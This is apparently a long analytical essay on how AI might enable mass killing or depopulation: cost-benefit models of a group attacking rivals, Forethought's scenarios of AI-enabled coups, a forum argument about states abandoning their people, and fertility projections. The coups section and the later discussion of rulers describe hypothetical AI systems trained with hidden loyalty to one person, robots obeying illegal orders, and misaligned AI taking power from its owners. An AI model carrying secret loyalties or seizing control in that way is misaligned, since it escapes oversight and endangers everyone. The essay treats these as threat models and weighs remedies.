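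From this YonatanK concludes that AI is "guaranteed to be lethal for the average person", which is far more than the argument supports. Let *m* be the chance that a misaligned AI kills most people, and *h* the chance that, if that doesn't happen, people use an obedient AI to do it. The total risk is then

*m* + (1 − *m*)*h*.

With invented values of 10% for *m* and 5% for *h*, the total is 14.5%, and solving alignment completely would still leave 5%. The total is close to 100% only if *m* or *h* is, and YonatanK doesn't estimate either. The bounty has a more modest aim, which is to get people to examine the danger and give it some weight, however low.

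YonatanK favours stopping AI development, which would remove both dangers. People who worry about extinction might then find allies among the many who have never thought about the long-term future but don't want anyone to kill them.

### When an attack would pay

Suppose a group that controls powerful AI can either share the world with its rivals or try to kill them. Let *p* be the chance that the attempt succeeds, *V* the value to the group of sole control, *L* the loss if the attempt fails, and *S* the value of the group's share if everyone goes on living together. In purely selfish terms, attacking pays when

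*pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *S*,

which is the same as

*p* > (*S* + *L*) / (*V* + *L*).

If sole control is worth 1, failure is worth −1 and the group's present share is worth 0.5, the chance of success has to exceed 75% for an attempt to be worthwhile. A 50% chance would be far too low, because the group would be risking the share it already has and would probably die if it lost.

AI could raise *p* by reducing the number of people who have to go along with the plan. Suppose each person independently has a 99% chance of cooperating and keeping quiet, and nothing else can go wrong. A plot that needs 1,000 people then has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of succeeding. With 100 people the chance is 37%, and with 28 it is just over 75%. Replacing most of the helpers with AI could therefore make an attack worthwhile even if the weapons were no deadlier than today's.

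Human helpers don't decide independently of one another. One betrayal can bring down a whole plot, and a plot that looks certain to succeed can draw in people who would have preferred to stay out. Machines may behave even more alike. A thousand robots running the same software are closer to one helper than to a thousand, so they might all obey, but a hacker who found one flaw might also stop them all.

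AI could also lower the threshold. If a group could strike from a safe distance, or pass off its attack as a natural epidemic, it would lose less if the attack failed. With *L* at 0.2 instead of 1, the threshold would be a 58% chance of success.

The formula assumes that the deaths of billions don't matter to the killers. Almost anyone would be horrified to gain the world this way, so *V* is negative for them and they wouldn't attack at any odds. The argument therefore depends on the few people who wouldn't mind. Mars_Will_Be_Ours, who replied to YonatanK, expects such people to be more common at the top, because those willing to lie to their superiors get promoted faster. Competition between states might cause deaths on a similar scale without anyone wanting a genocide, according to *Doom argument without ASI or misalignment*, but populectomy requires someone to give the order.

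### Helpers in past mass killings

The historical premise is that killing on this scale takes many helpers, and that the helpers' fear of being next restrains it. The evidence for the first claim is much better. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that 175,000 to 210,000 people took part in the Rwandan genocide of 1994. At least 500,000 people died, and a death toll of 500,000 would mean about one participant for every two or three victims.

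Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) describes a difficult case for the second part, a German police battalion of about 500 middle-aged reservists in occupied Poland. Before their first massacre, in July 1942, the commander told the older men that anyone who didn't feel up to shooting Jews could step out, and only about a dozen did at first. The battalion went on to shoot at least 38,000 people and put 45,000 more on trains to the Treblinka death camp. Browning explains the men's behaviour mainly by conformity, deference to authority and concern for their careers. The men had little reason to think they would be next, because their government had marked out the victims as a separate people.

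The fear of being killed next matters more when nobody knows where the killing will stop. About a fifth of Cambodia's people died under the Khmer Rouge between 1975 and 1979, and the regime also purged its own officers. Some officers, including Hun Sen and Heng Samrin, fled to Vietnam to escape the purges and returned with the Vietnamese army that overthrew the regime. Their fear helped end the killing, but only with a foreign invasion and after well over a million people had died.

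A plan to kill almost everyone on Earth would resemble the Cambodian case more than the German one, since most potential helpers would also be targets. The premise may therefore be right about populectomy even though it explains poorly why genocides are rare. The premise would fail if the planners could convince enough helpers that they were safe, or hide the purpose of the work, as happened on the Manhattan Project, where most workers did not know they were building a bomb.

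Soldiers who refused orders have made a difference when there were enough of them. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian would not lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him, and other commanders carried out the crackdown, which killed hundreds of people and possibly thousands. In Romania that December, much of the army changed sides, and Nicolae Ceaușescu, who had ruled for 24 years, lost power the same day.

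Dictators have the most to fear from the people around them. The political scientist Milan Svolik studied 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed about two-thirds of them, and popular uprisings about a tenth. A ruler who could replace generals and ministers with obedient AI would be rid of the people who have most often overthrown dictators.

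### Taking power without soldiers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a small group, or even one person, might use AI to seize power in an established democracy. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. It identifies three ways AI could make human supporters unnecessary.

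A leader could openly insist on machines that are loyal to him. In one of the report's scenarios, the armed forces buy robot soldiers during a crisis, and the head of state argues that the robots should obey him because he is the commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and his orders, but nobody settles which takes priority when the two conflict. In some situations, the robots will then obey an illegal order that could help him stage a coup.

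The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might replace its researchers with AI systems and tell them to make the next generation loyal to him. Each generation would pass the loyalty on, and armed forces would eventually buy weapons that the company's AI had designed. Forethought accepts that this would be very difficult today, since developers can only train basic, easily discovered deception into a model. The plan becomes more plausible if one company's AI is so far ahead that nobody else can check its work.

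A few people might keep the best AI for themselves and use it to hack military robots or build an army in secret. They wouldn't have to control all of a country's forces. Some past coups needed only a few battalions, because the plotters kept everyone else from intervening.

A coup of this kind doesn't require mass killing, and most people who seize a country want to rule it. The risk of populectomy comes afterwards, when the new ruler could replace even the allies who helped with the coup with AI. Forethought warns that such concentrated power could lead to atrocities. *AI-enabled coups*, the LessWrong post that announced Forethought's report, adds that something similar might let one person take over the world.

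Forethought's remedies also suggest that some kinds of alignment could help. It recommends that AI systems refuse to take part in coups, that armed forces use several suppliers, and that no single person be able to command enough robots to seize power. A robot that refused an unlawful order would do what Xu did, and if every robot ran the same software, they would all refuse. AI aligned only with its owner would remove the check that human helpers used to provide, but AI aligned with the law could restore it. However, generals may not trust a weapon to decide which orders are lawful, and the courts and the president might disagree in a constitutional crisis.

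### A company at war with its government

Critch and Tsimerman describe a scenario they call omnicide by institutions, in which the killers act out of fear rather than greed. By 2029, robotics companies own machines that can mine, manufacture and build more machines without outside help. Governments feel threatened, but legislatures can't agree on how to respond because support for the companies has become a partisan issue. Employees begin to rely on their company's robots for protection and become more loyal to the company than to their country. Those who object resign, so the remaining workforce grows more hostile to the government.

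Then foreign drones spy on one company's site. The company destroys them and, without permission, attacks drone bases abroad. Its government sends in the police. The executives fear for their lives and secretly launch a cyberattack on the government, hoping to distract it and turn its anger on the foreign enemy. The government traces the attack and sends in the military, and companies around the world start fighting their own governments. Another company, whose robots have secretly made a pathogen and a vaccine, responds to the next government attack by releasing the pathogen everywhere by drone. It hopes to trade the vaccine for safety, but the negotiations fail and most people die within months.

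Fear considerably lowers the chance of success needed to justify an attack under the formula. If the executives expect to lose their freedom or their lives, the value of their share under coexistence becomes negative. With *S* at −0.5, and *V* and *L* still at 1, they would gain from an attack with any chance of success above 25%. So a company whose executives feel threatened could be more dangerous than a secure one that wanted to rule the world.

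The helpers in this scenario expect the vaccine to protect them, so they are in much the same position as the German policemen. But the company's strategy makes little sense, because threatening to release the pathogen would have given it more bargaining power than releasing it did. It would also be risking its employees' lives on a vaccine it could hardly have tested in a real epidemic.

Companies have fought wars before. The British East India Company had an army of more than 200,000 in the early 19th century and used it to conquer much of India. But many of its Indian soldiers rebelled in 1857, and the British government took over the company's territories the following year. A company with robot soldiers would not have to fear a mutiny unless someone hacked the robots.

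### Disarming rivals instead of killing them

In a reply to YonatanK, Mitchell Porter doubts that the leaders of a great power would exterminate anyone just because they could. He thinks such people can contemplate terrible acts but seldom want everybody dead. If they gained an overwhelming advantage, he expects they would take advanced technology away from all other countries and reduce the people there to living as peasants.

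In the earlier example, a ruler starts with a share worth 0.5. If disarming everyone else raises this to 0.95, killing them can add at most 0.05. The ruler would therefore get 90% of the possible gain without killing people who had already submitted. If killing them still carried a risk of total failure, it would be worthwhile only with a chance of success above 97.5%.

YonatanK's best answer concerns *The Peace War*, a Vernor Vinge novel that Porter had brought up. In the book, scientists and managers from an American laboratory use a new technology to disable the superpowers' weapons. Plagues then kill most of humanity, and the new rulers, who may have released them, forbid everyone else from using advanced technology. YonatanK replies that a novelist needs an oppressed population so that the heroes have something to fight, whereas rational rulers would avoid creating one so they wouldn't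 have to defend themselves against it. This implies that a ruler is safer with no opponents than with disarmed ones.

Whether this is right depends on how likely disarmed people are to overthrow the ruler. If the chance is 0.1% each year, the risk over 50 years is about 5%. Counting an overthrow as a loss of 1, disarmament is then worth about 0.85, and killing would have to succeed more than 93% of the time to be better for the ruler. If the yearly chance is 1%, the risk over 50 years is about 40% and the threshold falls to 59%. The lower yearly chance seems more realistic, because machines that could find and kill eight billion people could probably also keep watch over them. In that case Porter's argument is stronger, at least for rulers who care about power rather than about how many people exist.

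His alternative could still kill billions. Roughly half of the people alive today eat food grown with synthetic nitrogen fertiliser, which is made in large chemical plants. A conqueror could take away other countries' weapons and computer chips and leave those plants running, but returning those countries to peasant farming would cause the worst famine in history, even if he didn't want anyone to starve.

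Porter also points out that no country has ever had such an advantage, because a rival has always been close behind. Mars_Will_Be_Ours similarly argues that the rich and powerful mostly compete with one another, so a plan to kill most people would probably meet opposition from at least one major country.

### Who would be in charge afterwards

Porter's other objection is that human rulers would not stay in control for long. He expects AI that can act for itself to lead to superintelligence, because such an AI has a use for greater intelligence. People might still rule in name, but the AI would do nearly all the thinking behind their decisions. According to a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, someone who seizes power with AI has to trust it and can't easily use other people to keep it under control, so a misaligned system could take the power for itself.

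YonatanK answers that rational people would not create AI overlords unless they had to. A group that had eliminated its rivals could stop at whatever level of AI had won the war. This is coherent, but it requires the group to win while its AI is strong enough to defeat everyone else and still too weak to threaten its owners. Alexey Turchin, another recipient of the bounty, says that this kind of danger exists only if AI gets stuck partway to superintelligence. Mars_Will_Be_Ours expects at least one more long lull in AI progress before superintelligence arrives. A longer lull would give a group more chances to attempt populectomy.

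Some readers want to use superintelligence to prevent the attack. Chris Leong told YonatanK that ordinary defences only buy time, and that a superintelligence aligned with people's wishes might protect them permanently. He suggested that it could block catastrophes and otherwise leave humanity alone, or that rival groups could merge their systems into one. Leong concedes that most of his suggestions are weak individually but thinks that together they are a decent response. They all require somebody to decide what the superintelligence is for, and a person planning populectomy would try to make that decision first.

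### What the survivors would count for

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, agrees with YonatanK that people neglect this danger, but he does not consider it an existential risk. He thinks someone who killed most of humanity and took control would probably have a vision of the future and quickly rebuild civilisation to fit it. He expects the new world to preserve many human values and, unless its ruler were a sadist, to contain more joy than suffering. He calls the outcome a "mild s-risk" (an s-risk is usually a risk of suffering on a vast scale). He also says it would be a real catastrophe that would kill him and everyone he knows.

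In the terms used here, populectomy is omnicide and an extreme depopulation, but not extinction. How much the distinction matters depends partly on how much weight someone gives to future generations. Turchin remarked that if humanity survives, a person's risk of dying this way resembles the risk of dying of old age. YonatanK replied that most people hardly think of ageing as a risk, but would certainly see the killing of their friends and relatives as one. Turchin then said he opposes killing anyone now alive. YonatanK answered that Turchin therefore needs a plan for stopping the people who would use AI to kill. Turchin replied that another option is a benevolent AI that cares about everyone who has ever lived.

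YonatanK also objects to Herd's ranking because it lets a small group of thinkers choose between terrible outcomes on everyone else's behalf. Somebody who thought extinction far worse might even hide the danger of billions of deaths from the public, in order to win support against misaligned AI. Herd has done nothing of the kind, since he has published an essay called *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*

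## When states compete by abandoning their own people

Populectomy requires a ruler who wants most people dead, or at least doesn't mind. The anonymous *Doom argument without ASI or misalignment* argues that rivalry between countries would be enough to cause a similar death toll without such a ruler. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) Its reasoning is that once machines did the work, a government that kept supporting its people would lose to one that had stopped.

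The argument comes from a single 2026 forum post, its author's first, which drew few replies. But the author numbers every step, which makes it easy to see where the reasoning is weak.

### The argument in four steps

The post's seven premises and fourteen conclusions reduce to a short chain:

1. A country's power comes from military strength and trade, and both have always needed workers. A government that killed its own people made itself weaker.
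2. AGI will do most of that work, so power will no longer depend on having a population.
3. Most factories, farms and supply chains exist to serve people. A government could turn them over to weapons, industry and exports, and become many times more powerful.
4. A country with so large an advantage can overrun the others. Once one government does this, the rest must copy it or lose.

Other countries could stop the first government from eliminating its people only by preemptively attacking a nuclear power, and the author thinks they probably wouldn't. Every government therefore eliminates its people or falls to one that has.

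Kulveit and colleagues give similar reasons for the first step. Even the autocrats who once ruled South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in schools, and this helped turn both countries into democracies about two generations later. But the forum author goes too far in claiming that killing one's own people has always been a losing move.

Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2015), in *Strategic Mass Killings*, modelled the conditions that make mass killing more likely and tested the model on data about countries and ethnic groups. They predict that mass killing is most likely where natural resources bring in a lot of money, labour is unproductive, society is polarised, and institutions limit how groups can divide the money. Suppose a country must share its oil money by population, and the ruling group makes up 60 of every 100 people. If the group kills half of the other 40, its share rises from 60%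 to 75%.

An economy run by machines could have similar conditions, with a large income from an asset and human labour worth very little. An equal dividend from AI profits would be a sharing rule of this kind, since every death would raise everyone else's payment. So the research supports the idea that people are in more danger when nobody needs their work. It gives less support to the part of the argument about rival states. An earlier version of *Strategic Mass Killings* argues that massacres are more likely in civil wars than in wars between states, because group size has less effect on who gets the money after a war between states. The people most at risk would then be a weaker group at home, and the stronger group would have no reason to kill its own members.

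### How much a country would gain

The author expects a many-fold advantage but gives no figures. Let *Y* be a country's output and *S* the part it spends on supporting people. If it goes on supporting them, it has *Y* − *S* left for weapons and industry. If it abandons them, it has *Y*. Abandoning them therefore multiplies what it can spend by

*Y* / (*Y* − *S*).

The numbers in this table are invented:

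| Output | Support for people | Left for arms and industry | Gain from abandoning people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 30 | 3.3 times as much |
| 1,000 | 70 | 930 | 7.5% |
| 10,000 | 70 | 9,930 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 7,000 | 3,000 | 3.3 times as much |

The first row shows the case the author has in mind. But an economy that can run without people will probably grow, because machines can build more machines. As output grows, the cost of keeping people at their present standard of living becomes trivial, and so does the gain from abandoning them.

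The gap could widen if countries reinvested whatever they had left. Suppose growth is proportional to reinvestment, and a country that reinvests everything grows by 50% a year. A country that spends 0.7% of its output on people then grows by 49.65%. After ten years, the first country is only about 2.4% ahead. Its lead would be even smaller if support stayed at 70 units, because 70 units would soon be much less than 0.7% of output.

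The author calls the contest winner-takes-all, but a simple model of battle suggests that a small edge would not be enough to take everything. In this model, which the engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War, each side loses weapons at a rate proportional to the number the enemy has. If the weapons are equally good and the two sides fight to the end, a force of *A* that beats a force of *B* has √(*A*² − *B*²) left. A force of 100 that meets one of 30 keeps about 95. A force of 10,000 that meets one of 9,930 keeps about 1,180, a loss of 88%, and a third country could then defeat it easily.

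### When people are still expensive

The argument is strongest if machines replace workers before the economy has grown much. An early advantage would also last. Suppose two countries each start with an output of 100 units a year, and supporting the population takes 70. Each invests whatever is left, and a country that invested all its output would grow by 50% a year. A country that abandoned its people would always have 3.3 times as much to invest as a rival that supported them, although the rival would be only about three years behind. After seven and a half years, the rival would be spending only a tenth of its output on its people. If the maximum growth rate were 5%, the rival would be about 25 years behind, and its spending on people would take 62 years to fall to a tenth of output.

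A government would gain most by acting early, but that is also when it would have the least experience of running a country without workers. If machines could do 95% of jobs but not the ones that kept the power stations running, killing the population would weaken the country just as it did in the past.

Supporting people might also become more expensive as the economy grows, because food needs land and machines may compete for it. Farming accounts for about 4% of the world's output today. Suppose that 4 of the 70 units spent on support are rent for land, which is certainly too much, and that rents rise in proportion to output. When output reaches 10,000, rent costs 400 units and total support costs 466. Abandoning people then brings a gain of about 5%, which is seven times the earlier figure but still far from a many-fold gain.

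The gain is still many-fold if people's consumption grows as fast as the economy, as in the last row of the table. But people in that row consume a hundred times as much as in the first, so they could give up 99% of it and be as well off as before.

The biggest mistake in the argument seems to be treating everything a country spends on its people as the cost of keeping them alive.

Suppose people need only 10 of the 70 units they consume to survive. With an output of 100, a government could cut consumption to that minimum and have 90 units for weapons and industry. Killing everyone would add 10 more, a gain of 11%. At the height of the Second World War, Britain spent about half its national income on the war and used rationing to keep people fed. A country that saw a rival redirecting its economy could do the same, so it would not have to kill its people to avoid losing. Competition between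 states is therefore a much stronger reason to expect poverty than mass death.

### Who would give the order

The author says the rational way to maximise global power is to eliminate the population. But the people in government who would have to make that decision may not want to maximise global power. Hendrycks and colleagues think states compete out of a need for security rather than a desire for dominance. This makes the rivalry more plausible, since no leader has to want conquest, but it also means a government could stop arming once nobody could gain by attacking it.

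Foreign pressure doesn't determine what rulers do, either. Åsblad (2022), in *Danger all Along*, studied the world's autocracies from 1960 to 2009 and found that only some dictators responded to a neighbour's military build-up by strengthening their own state. Dictators also fear rivals at home, and those with power-sharing institutions were freer to concentrate on the foreign threat. AI might weaken this domestic restraint by making rulers less dependent on human allies.

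*War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* questions whether international competition makes states extract more resources. It argues that competition at home gives leaders a reason to maximise their resources whatever happens abroad. If that is right, a government might strip its people of everything they had even in a world at peace, and ending rivalry between states would not make those people safe.

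One commenter on the forum post thought inertia alone made states unlikely to kill their own people for resources. Government budgets support this. In 2024 the United States spent about $1.5 trillion on Social Security, most of it for retired people, and about $0.9 trillion on defence, despite its rivalry with China. The commenter still expected that anything a state spent on welfare would be unavailable for autonomous weapons and supercomputers.

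The author replied that competition would overcome this inertia, because mass unemployment would make killing people profitable for the first time and governments would rush to do it, as they would with any good investment. But in the example with an output of 10,000, the whole gain is 0.7%. A country growing by 50% a year gains that much in a week, so few leaders would risk a revolt or their own lives for it.

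### Nuclear weapons on both sides

The commenter thought nuclear weapons were probably the biggest counterweight. Drones may be better than soldiers with guns, but they are not better strategic weapons than nuclear missiles, so a great power with fewer drones could still retaliate if attacked. It would not need as many warheads as the attacker. France has less than a tenth as many as Russia and still relies on them to deter an attack.

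The author answered that the first countries to reach this level of automation would all be nuclear powers already. This helps the argument in one way, because other countries would hesitate to attack a nuclear power that had begun to abandon its people. But it weakens the argument more, because if the main rivals have nuclear weapons too, the ruthless country can't simply overrun them, and they have much less reason to copy it. The nine nuclear-armed states contain nearly half of the world's population.

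Deterrence might be weaker against a country that had got rid of its people. Nuclear threats work partly because leaders don't want to lose their cities, and this country would mainly have machines to lose, many of which it could put underground. Its leaders would still fear for their own lives, though, and the machines would still need power stations. A country with several times the resources of its rivals might also build defences to stop most of their missiles, but a 0.7% advantage would hardly be enough.

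Countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally would be in much more danger. The commenter sees a precedent in the war in Ukraine, which gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s. If every government concludes that it needs nuclear weapons to be safe, the commenter adds, the spread of these weapons could itself become an existential risk.

### Competing to decide faster

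The commenter also recommended the essays of Fernando Borretti, who thinks rivalry between states will take away people's power but won't make them too expensive to support. In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, he imagines a world in 2036 or earlier in which businesses have replaced most workers. The government taxes the machine economy and pays welfare, which people spend on food and rent.

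Borretti expects the rich to lose their position next. In a war for survival, the state wants their factories, and they have no army to stop it from taking them. Governments that respect property usually do better because people work less hard if they expect the state to take what they earn. But obedient AI managers would keep working as before, whoever owned the company. *Against the Permanent Underclass* also questions whether the owners of capital could remain a ruling elite without a way to protect their property and keep a monopoly on violence.

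The government's leaders are the last people AI replaces. They need sleep, know less than their AI systems and take longer to decide, so a country gains an advantage in war by leaving more decisions to AI. Eventually the leaders only approve choices that AI has prepared for them. Borretti anticipates the objection that democracies have tended to outdo autocracies. He replies that every contest so far has been among humans, and that a democracy of apes would still lose to an autocracy of humans.

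This pressure is harder to dismiss than the one in *Doom argument without ASI or misalignment*. The cost of supporting people shrinks relative to a growing economy, but the disadvantage of waiting for them to make decisions grows as machines get faster. A government that takes an hour to respond to an attack is 60 times slower than a rival whose AI takes a minute, and 3,600 times slower than one whose AI takes a second. However, speed matters most in battle, and governments rarely have to decide on welfare or long-term strategy within the hour. A country could let machines shoot down missiles without letting them make decisions about welfare.

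Borretti compares people in the resulting world to mice in the walls of a factory, and to pets, which "live a comfortable life, and are then euthanized". He explains well why people couldn't resist the machines, but gives less reason to think the machines would kill them. He mainly suggests that a superhuman mind would see nothing of value in people and resent having to serve them. This again raises the question of whether an AI in control would care about people, which the argument about competition between states doesn't help answer.

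States could also try to agree on limits, though the forum author considers only a pre-emptive attack. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that each nation might insist on its adversaries keeping human control of their armed forces. A state may have reason to protect the authority of an enemy's leaders, since they may be less dangerous than weapons nobody controls. Such a treaty would be hard to verify because an inspector can count drones but can't easily tell whether a general or a machine is really making the decisions.

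A promise not to abandon one's own people might be easier to check, but China concealed the scale of a famine that killed tens of millions of its people between 1959 and 1961. The temptation to cheat would depend on how much a country stood to gain. A treaty might survive if breaking it increased a country's military resources by 0.7%, but it would be under great strain if breaking it more than tripled them.

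### Starvation and losses in war

In the post's scenario, governments would start by diverting resources rather than by massacring people. They would put land to other uses, and export food and water or use them elsewhere, until people lost their homes and starved. If people resisted, the state might turn to killing them with drones or viruses. The exports are a weak point in this scenario, because if every country abandoned its people, there would be nobody to buy the food. The scenario also requires much more than neglect, since a government would have to drive farmers off their land and keep them away.

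The author also claims that disempowerment "in the limit is basically genocide", but according to *Levels of Doom*, many people expect disempowerment without extinction. In a rich machine economy, those in control would usually gain little by diverting other people's food.

The commenter's essay, *Varieties of Doom*, describes a less extreme version as the most likely future. In that future, wars fought with lethal autonomous weapons kill people faster than ageing countries can replace them, and climate change makes food more expensive. At some point a government gets more security from an extra machine than from an extra person, so it stops treating the shrinking population as an emergency. This requires cheap, capable machines but not superintelligence, so a treaty banning only superintelligence would not prevent it.

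The commenter compares people to American horses. More than a million horses and mules went to the First World War, and cars and tractors later displaced most of the rest. The number of horses in the United States fell 75%, from about 26.5 million around 1920 to 6.7 million in 2023. The same fall would reduce today's American population of 340 million to about 85 million, roughly what it was in 1906, which would be a drastic depopulation but far from extinction.

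War alone would be unlikely to cause a 75% fall in population. The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people in the Second World War, roughly one in seven, and had regained its pre-war population by the mid-1950s. As machines get better at fighting, governments have less reason to send people into battle, although civilians would still be in danger. Most of the fall would therefore have to come from people having fewer children.

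## Fewer births instead of more deaths

A population can collapse even if everyone in it dies of old age, as long as each generation has far fewer children than the last. Critch and Tsimerman leave this route out of their taxonomy. Subhash Kak, a computer scientist at Oklahoma State University, made headlines in 2025 by warning that AI could help reduce the world's population to 100 million, a fall of almost 99%.

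Kak's statements were more guarded than the headlines. In NDTV's *AI May Reduce World Population To 100 Million By 2300, Expert Warns* (2025), he attributed the 100 million figure to unnamed demographers and gave the date as "2300 or 2380". He pointed to shrinking populations in Europe, China, Japan and South Korea, and said, "I'm not saying that these trends will continue", though he thought they would be very hard to reverse.

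His explanation has also varied. In the interview, he expected people to be reluctant to have children who would never find work. Yardbarker adds two causes: the cost of raising children and robots that replace people in relationships. A year earlier, in *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Kak (2024) had blamed technology that gives people more control over their bodies, along with AI-based social media that leads many to see no need for a family. The book's preface predicts a population collapse but gives no figure.

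### What a fall to 100 million requires

Demographers measure fertility by the average number of children a woman has in her lifetime. A population with low child mortality replaces itself at about 2.1 children per woman. The figure is above two because mothers have slightly more boys than girls, and some girls die before they can have children.

If fertility is *F*, each generation is *F*/2.1 times the size of the one before. Starting from 8.2 billion people, the population after *n* generations is roughly

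8.2 billion × (*F*/2.1)ⁿ.

With 30 years to a generation, the 275 years from 2025 to 2300 contain about 9.2 generations. To end at 100 million, each generation must be about 62% as large as the last, which means about 1.3 children per woman across the whole world for the entire period. Kak's later date of 2380 would require about 1.45. The result is very sensitive to the fertility rate:

| Children per woman | Size of each generation relative to the last | Population in 2300 |
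|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 110% | 19 billion |
| 2.1 | 100% | 8.2 billion |
| 1.8 | 86% | 2 billion |
| 1.5 | 71% | 380 million |
| 1.3 | 62% | 100 million |
| 1.0 | 48% | 9 million |
| 0.75 | 36% | 650,000 |

In the formula, the population starts shrinking at once, but real populations take decades to respond. dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* explains that the world's population is still rising because large generations have reached childbearing age and people are living longer. Even if those generations have small families, they have many babies in total, while relatively few people have reached the ages at which most deaths occur.

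This makes a large difference to long projections. *Very long range global population scenarios to 2300* (Gietel-Basten, Lutz and Scherbov, 2013) projects 2.3 to 2.9 billion people in 2200 if world fertility converges to about 1.5, while the formula gives only about 1.2 billion. The paper's model includes the age structure, falling death rates and a gradual change in fertility, which the formula leaves out.

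Longer lives delay the decline but don't stop it unless lifespans keep rising. Suppose fertility stays at 1.3 children per woman and everyone lives to 100 instead of 75. At any date the population would be about 70% larger, because more people from the older, larger generations would still be alive. It would still shrink at the same rate and would reach 100 million about 33 years later.

### How this compares with demographers' projections

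The latest United Nations projections (2024) show the world population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and falling to 10.2 billion by 2100. In a low-fertility version, cited in Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026), the population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and falls to 7.0 billion by 2100.

Recent births have been closer to the lower path than many demographers expected. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, think humanity has probably already dropped below replacement fertility for the first time. They expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, according to *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*. To fall from that peak to 100 million by 2300, fertility would have to be about 1.2 children per woman, or about 1.1 if the decline started from the UN's later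 and higher peak.

A fertility rate of about 1.3 is already ordinary for a country. Ajker Patrika's *পৃথিবীর জনসংখ্যা কি এবার কমতে শুরু করবে* puts Thailand below 1.2 and Uruguay at about 1.4, and South Korea recorded about 0.75 in 2024. The UN expects China's population to fall from 1.4 billion to 633 million by 2100, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024). But the world average is still about 2.2, and Kak's number requires fertility in every large region to fall to Thailand's level and stay near it for more than two centuries.

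A world of 100 million people would also require every group that has large families to stop growing early. North America has roughly 400,000 Amish, and their number has been doubling about every 20 years. That surely won't continue until 2300, because they would run out of farmland and more of their children would leave, but if it did, there would be more than five billion of them.

Samir KC of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) is one of the few demographers who have tried to project population as far ahead as 2300. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) gives his results for four scenarios that climate researchers use. In the central scenario, fertility settles at 1.75 and about 4.2 billion people are alive in 2300. The two lowest scenarios end at about 1 billion and the highest at more than 15 billion. KC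 writes in *Humanity after the peak* (2026) that the declines are not extinction scenarios. Population Connection's *Between 2 and 26 billion?* describes another study, with a median projection of 7.5 billion in 2300 and a range of 2 to 26 billion. Kak's figure is a tenth of KC's lowest result and a twentieth of the other study's low end.

These studies could be too optimistic if fertility keeps falling. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, found that where the number of children women have over their lifetimes has fallen low, it has not recovered. They conclude that persistent low fertility is likely, and point out that any rate below two, even a steady one, would make the population shrink indefinitely. This is good evidence for a long decline, but it doesn't tell us whether the world will settle at 1.8 or 1.3, and the table shows a twentyfold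 difference between them.

### How much of the decline AI would cause

World fertility fell from about four births per woman in the mid-1970s to 2.2 today, and almost all of the fall came before AI could have affected anyone's plans for a family. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick fitted a model to 236 countries and found that the trend the countries share peaked in 1978, and that the recent fall is concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women. AI taking over office work in rich countries would not easily explain this pattern.

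AI could still make the decline steeper, and even a small effect would add up if it lasted. Suppose KC's central scenario leaves out any effect from AI. If AI then cut births by 10% in each generation, about 1.6 billion people would be alive in 2300 instead of 4.2 billion. To reduce the population to 100 million by then, AI would have to cut births by about a third in each generation, starting now.

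There is some evidence that losing a job leads people to have fewer children. Del Bono, Weber and Winter-Ebmer found that Austrian women who unexpectedly lost their jobs had 5 to 10% fewer children over the following years than similar women who kept theirs. Most of the difference came from women in white-collar jobs, the kind of work that language models are most likely to take over.

Evidence about automation itself is more mixed. Anelli, Giuntella and Stella found that in American regions with more industrial robots, fewer people married and more divorced. Births within marriage fell, but births outside it rose, leaving overall fertility unchanged. In six European countries, Matysiak, Bellani and Bogusz found that robots tended to reduce fertility in heavily industrial and less educated regions, while fertility might even rise in better educated and more prosperous ones. Losing a wage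 makes children harder to afford, but it also means a parent gives up less income by staying home with them.

None of these studies covers an economy in which nobody can earn a living wage. People who lost their jobs in Austria could look for new ones, and they lived among neighbours who still had work. If wages disappeared everywhere, the effect on births would probably depend on whether people had another source of income.

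Comparing countries can also mislead. South Korea has the most robots per factory worker in the world and one of the lowest birth rates, but much of the link may come from low birth rates encouraging automation. As Wood Mackenzie notes, a shrinking workforce gives companies more reason to automate.

The second proposed cause is a fall in children's economic value to their parents. On family farms, children worked and later supported their parents, so a large family could be a source of income. According to a commentary from the Appia Institute, children have gone from an asset to a burden in the past 50 years. AI can reduce their economic value little further in rich countries, where pensions have already replaced most of what parents once received from their children. The effect could be larger in countries where parents still rely on their children's wages in old age.

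But if education no longer led to a better job, parents might also spend less on each child. South Korean parents pay for years of private tuition to keep up with other families. Kim, Tertilt and Yum used an economic model to estimate that the country's fertility would be 28% higher without this competition for status. That would raise a rate of 0.75 children per woman to only about 0.96, and parents might find something else to compete over.

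### AI companions and births

AI companions are chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. A person who is content with one might never look for a human partner, and so might never have children. In a 2025 report from the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University, 19% of American adults said they had chatted with an AI system designed to simulate a romantic partner. That figure includes people who were only curious, and it doesn't show whether users would otherwise have married. Lonely people may also be more likely to use companions, in which case users could have fewer children even if the software had no effect on them.

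To produce Kak's number by themselves, companions would have to lower world fertility from 2.2 to 1.3 children per woman. That would require about 41% of the women who would otherwise have become mothers to have no children, assuming the rest had families of the same size as now.

Childlessness is also only part of the present decline. Geruso and Spears find that smaller families among parents have contributed too, and AI companions are a poor explanation for married couples stopping at one child. South Korea's fertility rate fell below one child per woman in 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released. AI companions might still affect future births, especially if they become much more convincing, but they can't have caused most of the decline so far.

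### Ways AI could raise the population

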